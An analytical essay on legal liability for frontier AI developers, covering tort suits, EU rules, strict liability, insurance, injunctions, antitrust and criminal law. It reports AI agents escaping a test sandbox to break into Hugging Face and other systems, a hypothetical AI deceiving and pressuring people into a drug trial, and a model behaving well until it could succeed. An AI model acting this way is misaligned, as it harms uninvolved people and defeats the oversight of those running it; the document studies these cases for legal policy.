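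Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits cite the Hugging Face incident and that Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can bring such claims even if it has suffered no loss itself, so it avoids the problem Hugging Face would face over purely financial harm.

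### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas American judges are still considering whether it is one. The Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to private property without proving that the maker was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

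The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A maker remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale through updates or continued learning under its control.

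The directive would probably help a family like the Raines much more than it would help a company like Hugging Face. Only people can claim under it, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover harm caused by a model that escapes from a test before anyone has put it on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other AI cases.

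### Strict liability and the amount of risky activity

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Before adding an activity to this short list, judges consider how dangerous it is, whether reasonable care can reduce the danger, how common it is and how much it benefits society. Hugging Face would have some basis for arguing that testing hacking agents with the safeguards off belongs on the list, because few companies do it and the danger is obvious.

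A plaintiff may claim both that OpenAI was negligent and that such testing is abnormally dangerous, but good evidence for the first claim weakens the second. To prove negligence, the plaintiff would show that OpenAI could easily have prevented the break-in. For the second claim, it would want to show that even careful testing is unsafe.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues also describe courts as hesitant to extend strict liability to new categories of activity. They add that judges typically refuse to apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control.

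The case for changing this is largely that negligence law tends to ignore whether a risky activity was worth doing. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court may examine how carefully a lab tested a model without asking whether the lab should have trained it at all.

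Suppose a lab takes every reasonable precaution, but each run of a dangerous test still causes an expected $5 million of harm to outsiders. The first run is worth $10 million to the lab, and each further run is worth less.

| Test run | Value to the lab | Expected harm to others | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $5 million | +$5 million |
| Second | $8 million | $5 million | +$3 million |
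| Third | $6 million | $5 million | +$1 million |
| Fourth | $4 million | $5 million | −$1 million |
| Fifth | $2 million | $5 million | −$3 million |

Under negligence, the lab pays nothing because it has been careful, so it carries out all five runs, for a total net value of $5 million. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million per run, so it stops after the third, which raises the total to $9 million. Both rules give the lab a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, but only strict liability gives it a reason to do less of an activity that remains dangerous even with those precautions.

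### The argument over strict liability

Weil also argues that following best practice is not enough when nobody knows how to make the technology safe. A lab could apply every known safeguard and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The lab's engineers know more about its models than any regulator or judge, so he would make the lab pay for the harm and let it decide how to prevent it. Sometimes the lab would decide to delay a release. He answers the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that developers would hold back only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that society should want them to hold back then.

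That reply works only if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose each test run in the example also uncovers flaws in widely used software, and fixing them is worth $4 million to the public. All five runs are now worth doing, but under strict liability the lab still stops after three, and society loses $4 million. This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence, under which a court can count benefits to outsiders when it decides what was reasonable. Whether strict liability would slow frontier AI too much therefore depends on whether the benefits developers aren't paid for are larger than the harms they don't pay for, and no one has measured either.

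The most detailed proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. All the developers who contributed to a model would be liable for the whole loss and could then divide it among themselves. A developer that published a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Universities, business customers and ordinary users would be exempt, and a contract could not shift the cost onto them.

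The bill would not help Hugging Face, whose losses were far below these thresholds. But it may cover more than its title suggests, because it adds up the deaths caused by a developer's models over any twelve months. A chatbot with a billion users might cause 100 deaths in that time without any single event being a catastrophe.

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, a Boston College Law School article, Henderson (2026) calls strict liability for all AI a mistake because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot carry different dangers, and judges have long used negligence and product liability to deal with new machines. He also thinks no theory of tort can justify a separate system for harm done by AI. But he would allow tailored laws for AI activities that could cause a catastrophe, so his position is closer to the Institute's than it first appears. The Institute's bill covers only frontier models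 and large disasters, though it applies one rule to everything those models do.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would limit or remove most tort liability for the developers of general-purpose models and rely more on contracts. A lab and a business customer can agree in advance who will pay for which failures, and adjust the price accordingly. Ball thinks that lawsuits are costly, that judges and juries are poor at deciding highly technical questions, and that lawyers would gradually stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary accidents. As a compromise, he suggests shielding companies that meet good industry standards from liability.

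Contracts are a sensible way to deal with a customer whose accounting software makes mistakes, but they do much less for a stranger who never had the chance to negotiate. Ball accepts that contracts cannot deal with catastrophes and suspects that other harm to uninvolved people is fairly rare. That is harder to believe now that OpenAI has had to warn more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done. If an uninvolved victim cannot sue, they bear the loss, even though the developer was in a far better position to prevent it.

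### Bills that would widen or limit liability

In a poll of American voters described in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% said that companies definitely or probably should be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. Some legislators have moved to expand liability and others to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. The Institute's companion bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, would have states classify frontier models as products.

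The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a state bill, is nearly the opposite of the Institute's main proposal. As introduced in February, it would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. Critical harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

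Oddly, under this bill a developer could owe damages if its agents carelessly caused 99 deaths but might owe nothing if they carelessly caused 100. The bill removes the duty of ordinary care where carelessness would do the most damage, though there is a reasonable case for rewarding companies that publish and follow safety plans.

Companies have resisted even liability based on fault. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue frontier developers whose lack of reasonable care led to serious harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that a maker of electric motors cannot guarantee that nobody will use one in a bomb. The comparison fits models that anyone can download better than it fits models that the developer hosts and can withdraw.

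Congress could override all of this. Weil notes that it did so for guns in 2005, with a law that shields manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two federal proposals from June 2026: a blueprint from OpenAI and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. For an injured person, the most important part of any such law may be whether it preserves state tort claims.

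### Whether liability makes companies safer or slows them down

The best-known evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from medical implants. Around 1990, a jaw implant made by a small firm, Vitek, began to fail in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly.

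The study is a reason to worry about placing liability on AI developers, because a lab can be in DuPont's position. A lab that earns a small fee from a start-up that uses its model to advise surgeons, and could owe billions for a mistake, may refuse to serve such start-ups. But patents don't measure patients' welfare, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been as bad as Vitek's. The shock was also unusually severe because the suppliers earned very little from implants and had little control over how their customers designed them, whereas a lab has more control over its model.

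More moderate liability may instead encourage research. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), studied American manufacturers and found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average level in their sample, liability was associated with a 15% increase in research spending as a share of sales, probably in part because companies were looking for safer designs. These are correlations across firms, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the patent comparison.

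Evidence on whether liability improves safety is mixed. Using data from every US state between 1970 and 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that no-fault car insurance, which restricts drivers' liability to one another, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. Other studies of these laws have found no effect. In medicine, Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater malpractice liability was generally not associated with better care. But doctors rarely pay damages themselves, and their insurance premiums often depend more on their speciality than on their record. A lab that had to pay for its own accidents would therefore have a stronger reason to prevent them than most doctors have to prevent theirs.

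## When damages cannot restrain a company

The threat of damages makes a company careful only about harm it could pay for. If a court orders it to pay more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left and bear the rest of the loss. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if it could cause enough harm.

### When the harm is larger than the company

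Suppose a frontier developer has $200 billion in assets, and one of its models could do $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by disabling power grids and payment systems in several countries. A precaution that costs $500 million would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion to society, twice its cost. But the company cannot lose more than its $200 billion, so the precaution is worth only 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million to it. This is less than the precaution costs, so a company that considers only money would skip it.

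A stricter liability rule does not help here, because there is only $200 billion to collect whether a court finds the company negligent for skipping the precaution or holds it strictly liable without asking about precautions.

The company also has no financial reason to make a very large accident smaller. An emergency shutdown system might spare the public $700 billion by cutting the damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion. The company would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by installing the system.

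The $200 billion is close to the amount Anthropic actually has. Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing as showing about $131 billion on hand. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in its November IPO. Victims of a disaster might get much less than that, because customers would probably leave and other creditors would want their money too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

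Google could pay far more in damages than a start-up could, so the same law restrains Google more. That gives rich companies a reason to leave the most dangerous work to small ones, or to subsidiaries that own very little.

Executives do not think only about money, of course. But if fear or conscience restrains them, the law of damages adds little.

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. The threat of damages therefore gives a company no reason to avoid such a disaster, however much the company owns. The threat could be nearly as ineffective if people survived but the disaster left their country without working courts.

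### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

A driver with no savings can still pay for a serious crash, because the law makes drivers buy insurance. Anthropic has warned that insurance may not work for the worst AI accidents. In its October filing, as Nolan reports, it told investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. The company kept the warning in the amended version of 10 November, which Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites against it.

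Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company believes insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money.

Companies list every danger they can think of in IPO filings, partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. Anthropic's warning about a worst-case disaster is therefore a legal precaution rather than a calculation of risk. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has already had a loss its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A $1 trillion disaster would cost more than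 600 times as much. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. After a disaster, holders of these promises could compete with the victims for the same money.

Insurers have been retreating from AI more generally. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related harm from corporate policies by April 2026. Semafor compares the problem with insurance against hacking in the 2010s, when insurers had no record of past losses and lost a lot of money. They later raised prices, covered less and built better models of the risk. Insurers may learn to price ordinary AI accidents in the same way, but they can't use past losses to price a global catastrophe.

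### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, who favours strict liability, has proposed making companies pay for the largest risks before a disaster happens. His idea depends on smaller accidents with similar causes. In one of his examples, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some become seriously ill. The company discovers this and shuts the system down.

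The patients can sue, and the company can easily afford to compensate them. But the company was lucky, because a system that will deceive people to complete a task might have done something far worse if it had been running a bank or a weapons laboratory. Ordinary damages cover only the patients' injuries, so Weil would let the court add punitive damages, an award on top of compensation, to charge the company for the larger risk it took.

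Suppose that using a system for a year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million. There is also a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident with similar causes. To make the company bear the $100 million on average, the court must set the extra award for the smaller accident at

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

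A company deciding whether to use the system then faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, so it has the right incentive even though nobody could collect the $1 trillion. A developer with $200 billion could pay the award and would have good reason to fear it.

The method stops working if smaller accidents are too rare. If a smaller accident also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the award would be $100 million ÷ 0.0001 = $1 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. With $200 billion in assets, the company can pay the award only if the smaller accident has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance, five times that of the disaster.

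### Objections to Weil's proposal

The award is proportional to the chance of the disaster, which nobody knows. The company in the example would owe an extra $100 million if a jury put the chance at 1 in a million, and $1 trillion if the jury put it at 1 in 100, which is lower than some AI executives have said in public.

The court would also have to estimate the odds for this company, given the precautions it took. A cheap filter might halve the chance of the smaller accident but do nothing about the disaster. If courts kept the award at $10 billion, the filter would save the company $50 million a year on average, although the public would be in just as much danger of the disaster and less likely to get a warning. To cancel that saving, a court would have to raise the award to $20 billion. By the same reasoning, a company that halved the chance of the disaster should owe half as much after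 an accident. A jury would have to work all this out from a single accident and the testimony of experts who disagree.

A defender of the proposal can answer that courts already have to guess at probabilities in negligence cases, and that leaving the disaster out of the award amounts to guessing that its probability is zero, which is probably a worse guess. This is a good argument for some extra damages, but a weaker one for letting a jury choose between $100 million and $1 trillion.

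American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the patients' injuries were worth $20 million, a $10 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone hurt by a global disaster. The Court does let juries consider harm that could have happened but didn't. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million punitive award where the actual damages were $19,000, but the potential harm there was mainly to the company that had sued.

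Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that rule. It could also make companies pay a penalty to the state, which would avoid awarding $10 billion to a few patients, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines as well.

There may also be too few warning accidents. If a dangerous model behaved well until it could succeed, the first accident would be the disaster. In other cases there may be too many accidents for the courts to handle. If a company had 80 related accidents a year, the extra award for each would be only $100 million ÷ 80 = $1.25 million. These awards would add up to the correct total only if somebody sued and won all 80 times. Most victims of a minor intrusion will never go to court, and some won't know that it happened.

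Any liability gives a company some reason to hide its accidents, and a possible $10 billion award for a small accident would make that reason much stronger. Any law based on Weil's proposal would therefore need to require companies to report accidents and penalize them heavily for concealment.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Suppose the law required the developer in the first example to insure itself for the full $1 trillion. The $500 million precaution would cut the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion. If the insurer lowered the premium by the same amount, the developer would save $1 billion by spending $500 million, so it would take the precaution.

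Using insurance to restrain AI developers relies on insurers being able to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. Insurers in other industries inspect their customers and make coverage conditional on precautions, and they sometimes find new ways to prevent losses. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't paid for that benefit, so too few homeowners do it. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from every house that doesn't burn, so it may pay for prevention that no single owner would. An insurer that covered several frontier developers could similarly gain by funding safety research they could all use.

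Finding $1 trillion of coverage would be difficult, and an insurer that covers only the first $50 billion of damage has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the law it passed, as later amended, the owner of a large reactor must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law also caps the total they must pay at roughly $16 billion. A similar pool of AI developers could hold more money than any one of them, and its members would know far better than an ordinary insurer what to inspect. If the law capped the pool's liability too, its members would be judgment-proof for any damage above the cap.

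Compulsory insurance could also work as a licence. If no insurer would cover a model at any price, the developer would not be allowed to release it. This would stop some dangerous projects without anybody having to win a lawsuit, but it would leave a major public decision to insurance companies, which might refuse cover because a model was dangerous or merely because it was unfamiliar. It would also do nothing about the risk of extinction, because insurers have no reason to charge for a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim.

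### Asking a judge to stop the work

An injunction does not depend on what a company can pay. A judge orders the company to stop doing something, and if its managers disobey, the judge can fine or jail them for contempt of court. The judge can also issue the order before anyone is hurt.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an order of this kind against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) identifies the four as Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private group can use it to obtain an injunction or get money back, but not to claim damages.

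The nonprofits say that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A public nuisance is something that harms the health or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke. Courts have been ordering people to stop nuisances for centuries. The plaintiffs allege two main kinds of conduct:

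- The companies' models have already broken the law without human direction. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the complaint mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a way around the paywall on Georgia's vote count data.
- The companies keep building more powerful models although they know that they have no reliable way to control them. Much of the evidence for this is what their leaders have said. Platkin LLP, a firm that represents the nonprofits, quotes Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

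The first allegation is easier to prove, but its examples all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta could reasonably ask why a judge should stop its work because of what a competitor's agents did. The second allegation applies to all five companies, but it is mostly about harm that hasn't happened. Musk made his remark in 2014, before today's models existed, so it shows only that he was worried then.

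Accounts of the requested order differ slightly. Claims Journal says it would bar the companies from further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the halt would last until the companies could address the dangers. If nobody knows how to address them, the two versions would have nearly the same effect for now.

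Suing five companies at once partly answers the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway, because one court order would stop most of the American competition, though it would not stop Chinese developers. The nonprofits also object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products as "inevitable".

### Whether a court would order a halt

The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests that even before this suit, lawyers doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. The first obstacle is standing, which means having enough of a personal stake in a dispute to bring it to court. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that the challenged practice cost it money or property, so fear of dying in a future disaster is not enough. But in 2023 the California Supreme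 Court held that an organisation can qualify if it spent staff time responding to the practice for reasons other than the lawsuit. A nonprofit that had to drop other projects to deal with chatbots or runaway agents might pass that test, so standing may be less of a problem in California than in federal court.

A bigger problem is that a judge who halted "frontier" development would have to decide which models are too advanced, what counts as a sufficient safeguard, and when the companies have done enough to start again, and then supervise five of the most complicated businesses in the world. California judges can decline to decide an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or a regulator. The companies could add that the federal government has so far chosen not to regulate AI on a large scale. The nonprofits could reply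 that they need a court because there is no regulator to whom a judge could leave the question.

Such an order is easier to get when a statute requires the government to review the activity first, as a biotechnology case shows. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, on a field in California, and an appeal court upheld the order against that experiment the next year. A federal statute required the government to assess the test's environmental effects before approving it, and the government had not done so properly. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. The researchers went ahead in 1987, after further review. The nonprofits have no comparable statute about AI, so they are asking a judge to weigh the danger itself.

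If the plaintiffs wanted a temporary injunction to force a halt before trial, a California court would normally also require them to guarantee money for the defendants' losses in case the order turned out to be wrong. Five AI developers could lose many billions of dollars if stopped for a few months, and no charity could guarantee that much.

State governments do not have to give that guarantee in California, and an attorney general does not need to show a loss of money or property to use the Unfair Competition Law. States have also asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human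 values. Florida's demand is much more practical, because a judge can check whether an outside inspector is present but can hardly check whether a model has the right values.

A judge could issue a still narrower order, forbidding a company to test hacking agents with their safeguards off unless it monitors them continuously and keeps them off the internet. It would be fairly easy to see whether the company had obeyed. The judge could base the order on an accident that has already happened, without needing an opinion about human extinction. But the order would leave the companies free to build more dangerous models.

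Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No ruling had been reported by early December. In response to Florida, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that policy should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

### The suit against slowing down together

Developers who followed that advice and agreed on a slower pace for the whole industry could be taken to court. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes an antitrust suit that four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, for example by fixing prices or limiting what they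 produce.

The alleged agreement was largely public. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and on the same day Altman, Musk and Hassabis each said they agreed. The subscribers also point to a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July. The statement mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

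The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on a slower pace, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind the slowdown, saying that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

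The suit looks weak on its facts. Four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything, and courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, such as private messages about who will delay what. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost by estimating how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been.

A real agreement would be harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers said price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was unsafe. Labs that agreed to train more slowly would be making a very similar argument. If a court ruled against them, they would owe three times the subscribers'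 losses, so even a small chance of that might keep them from talking.

The example of the $500 million precaution suggests that a competitive market does not encourage responsibility, at least for the largest risks, despite what the subscribers say. A company that pays for the precaution falls behind one that doesn't. Anthropic similarly warned investors in October that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position. Rowley has a better point about private agreements. If four companies set the pace of AI development among themselves, the public cannot check whether they are reducing a danger or protecting their profits.

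Amodei anticipated the legal problem in the essay, writing that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. It could enable them without taking part by granting a narrow waiver of the antitrust rules. Until it does, the companies have to be careful about how they end the nonprofits' case. If all five settled it by promising one another to slow down, subscribers could sue over that promise as well. The companies would be much safer obeying an order a judge imposed.

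## Criminal liability of AI companies and their officers

Damages compensate victims and injunctions restrain future conduct, but only a criminal court can convict people and send them to prison. A criminal case also doesn't require the victim to sue. Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by late August, and had formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

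Finding a crime to charge is difficult because a prosecutor must usually prove that a person committed a forbidden act with the required mental element. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they are not legal persons, and nobody at OpenAI told them to do it.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecution might be possible anyway. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world.

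But recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers, and no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended to.

The lawyers' best precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled machines at universities and military sites. Morris hadn't meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction. But he had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox. The comparison would be closer if OpenAI staff had known the agents were entering outside systems and had let them continue. An internal team did see forbidden internet access in May, so a prosecutor would want to know exactly what it saw.

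Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the hack. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but the order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. Britain's main hacking statute dates from 1990, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, on whether carelessly releasing a system that can do such harm should be a crime.

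### Recklessness when somebody dies

Homicide law is easier to apply to a dangerous product because reckless killing does not require an intent to hurt anyone. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted the company in 1980, and no executive stood trial.

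In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal accident investigators also faulted her for not watching the road, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly.

In a California case, by contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two large Presa Canario dogs killed a neighbour in her apartment building. She had heard repeatedly that the dogs were dangerous, and in about 30 incidents they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them through the building unmuzzled. The trial judge thought second-degree murder required awareness of a high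 probability of death, while an appeal court thought it enough to disregard a risk of serious injury. The state's Supreme Court held that it required awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

Knoller knew how those two dogs behaved, and she was walking them when they attacked. An AI executive's public estimate of the risk of extinction is much less specific than that knowledge. A closer parallel would be an executive who learned that a model had attacked hospital computers during a test and ran it again without new precautions, after which a patient died.

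The executive could still argue that the benefits justified the risk. But the jury would have to consider the benefits of running that test in that way, and a possible cure for cancer in 2035 would be mostly irrelevant to that question.

### Officers who could have prevented a violation

American food and drug law makes it much easier to convict an executive. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943. John Park was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left the cleaning to dependable subordinates, but he had earlier been warned about another warehouse. The Court upheld his conviction in 1975.

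Slabe explains that officers in these cases can be convicted even if they did not commit the violation or know about it. An officer could escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. This liability goes further than in the Zyklon B trial, where the judge advocate told the court it had to be sure the accused knew what the gas was for.

Congress has not yet made it an offence to let an AI agent enter outside computers without permission. If it did, the same rule could make the executive in charge of testing criminally liable, even if nobody had told him what the team saw in May. The rule is tolerable mainly because the penalties are usually small, such as Park's $250 fine. But in 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

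### How a company becomes guilty of a crime

In the United States, a company is guilty of any crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and for the company's benefit. For example, a firm can be convicted if a junior salesman bribes a customer.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a company used to be guilty under English law only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, which made large companies with many layers of management hard to convict. Since December 2023, a senior manager's offence has been enough to make the company guilty of an economic crime, and since 29 June 2026, of any crime. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that "senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The company can't defend itself by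 showing that it had reasonable procedures.

Neither country's rule helps prosecutors if no human committed an offence. American prosecutors might try to combine what different people knew. In 1987 an appeal court let a jury combine the knowledge of Bank of New England employees, who had each known something about a customer's unreported cash withdrawals. If a court did the same with OpenAI, it would treat the company as knowing about the sightings in May, the alert in June and the outage in July. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and combining employees' knowledge cannot create an intention that none of them had.

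### When a customer commits the crime

If a customer uses a model to commit a crime, a human is guilty, and the developer may be an accomplice. American law generally requires an accomplice to have wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates this requirement by comparing two companies.

Backpage ran a website full of prostitution advertisements. According to the indictment, its staff edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered, coached customers on getting past its moderators, and limited how many reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury later convicted three others.

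FedEx delivered drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. The government alleged that officials had warned FedEx several times and that it kept delivering even after courts convicted some of the pharmacies' owners. But FedEx had given these pharmacies the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped the case without explanation four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove intent. The case is weak as a precedent because there was no ruling. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

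A lab that sells one chatbot to everybody looks more like FedEx than Backpage. But a chatbot also gives detailed, personal help, much as Backpage's editors did, and can do so without any employee reading the conversation. If a person gave a criminal this kind of help, it would be good evidence that he wanted the crime to succeed, whereas a chatbot's help is mostly evidence of how carefully the developer built it.

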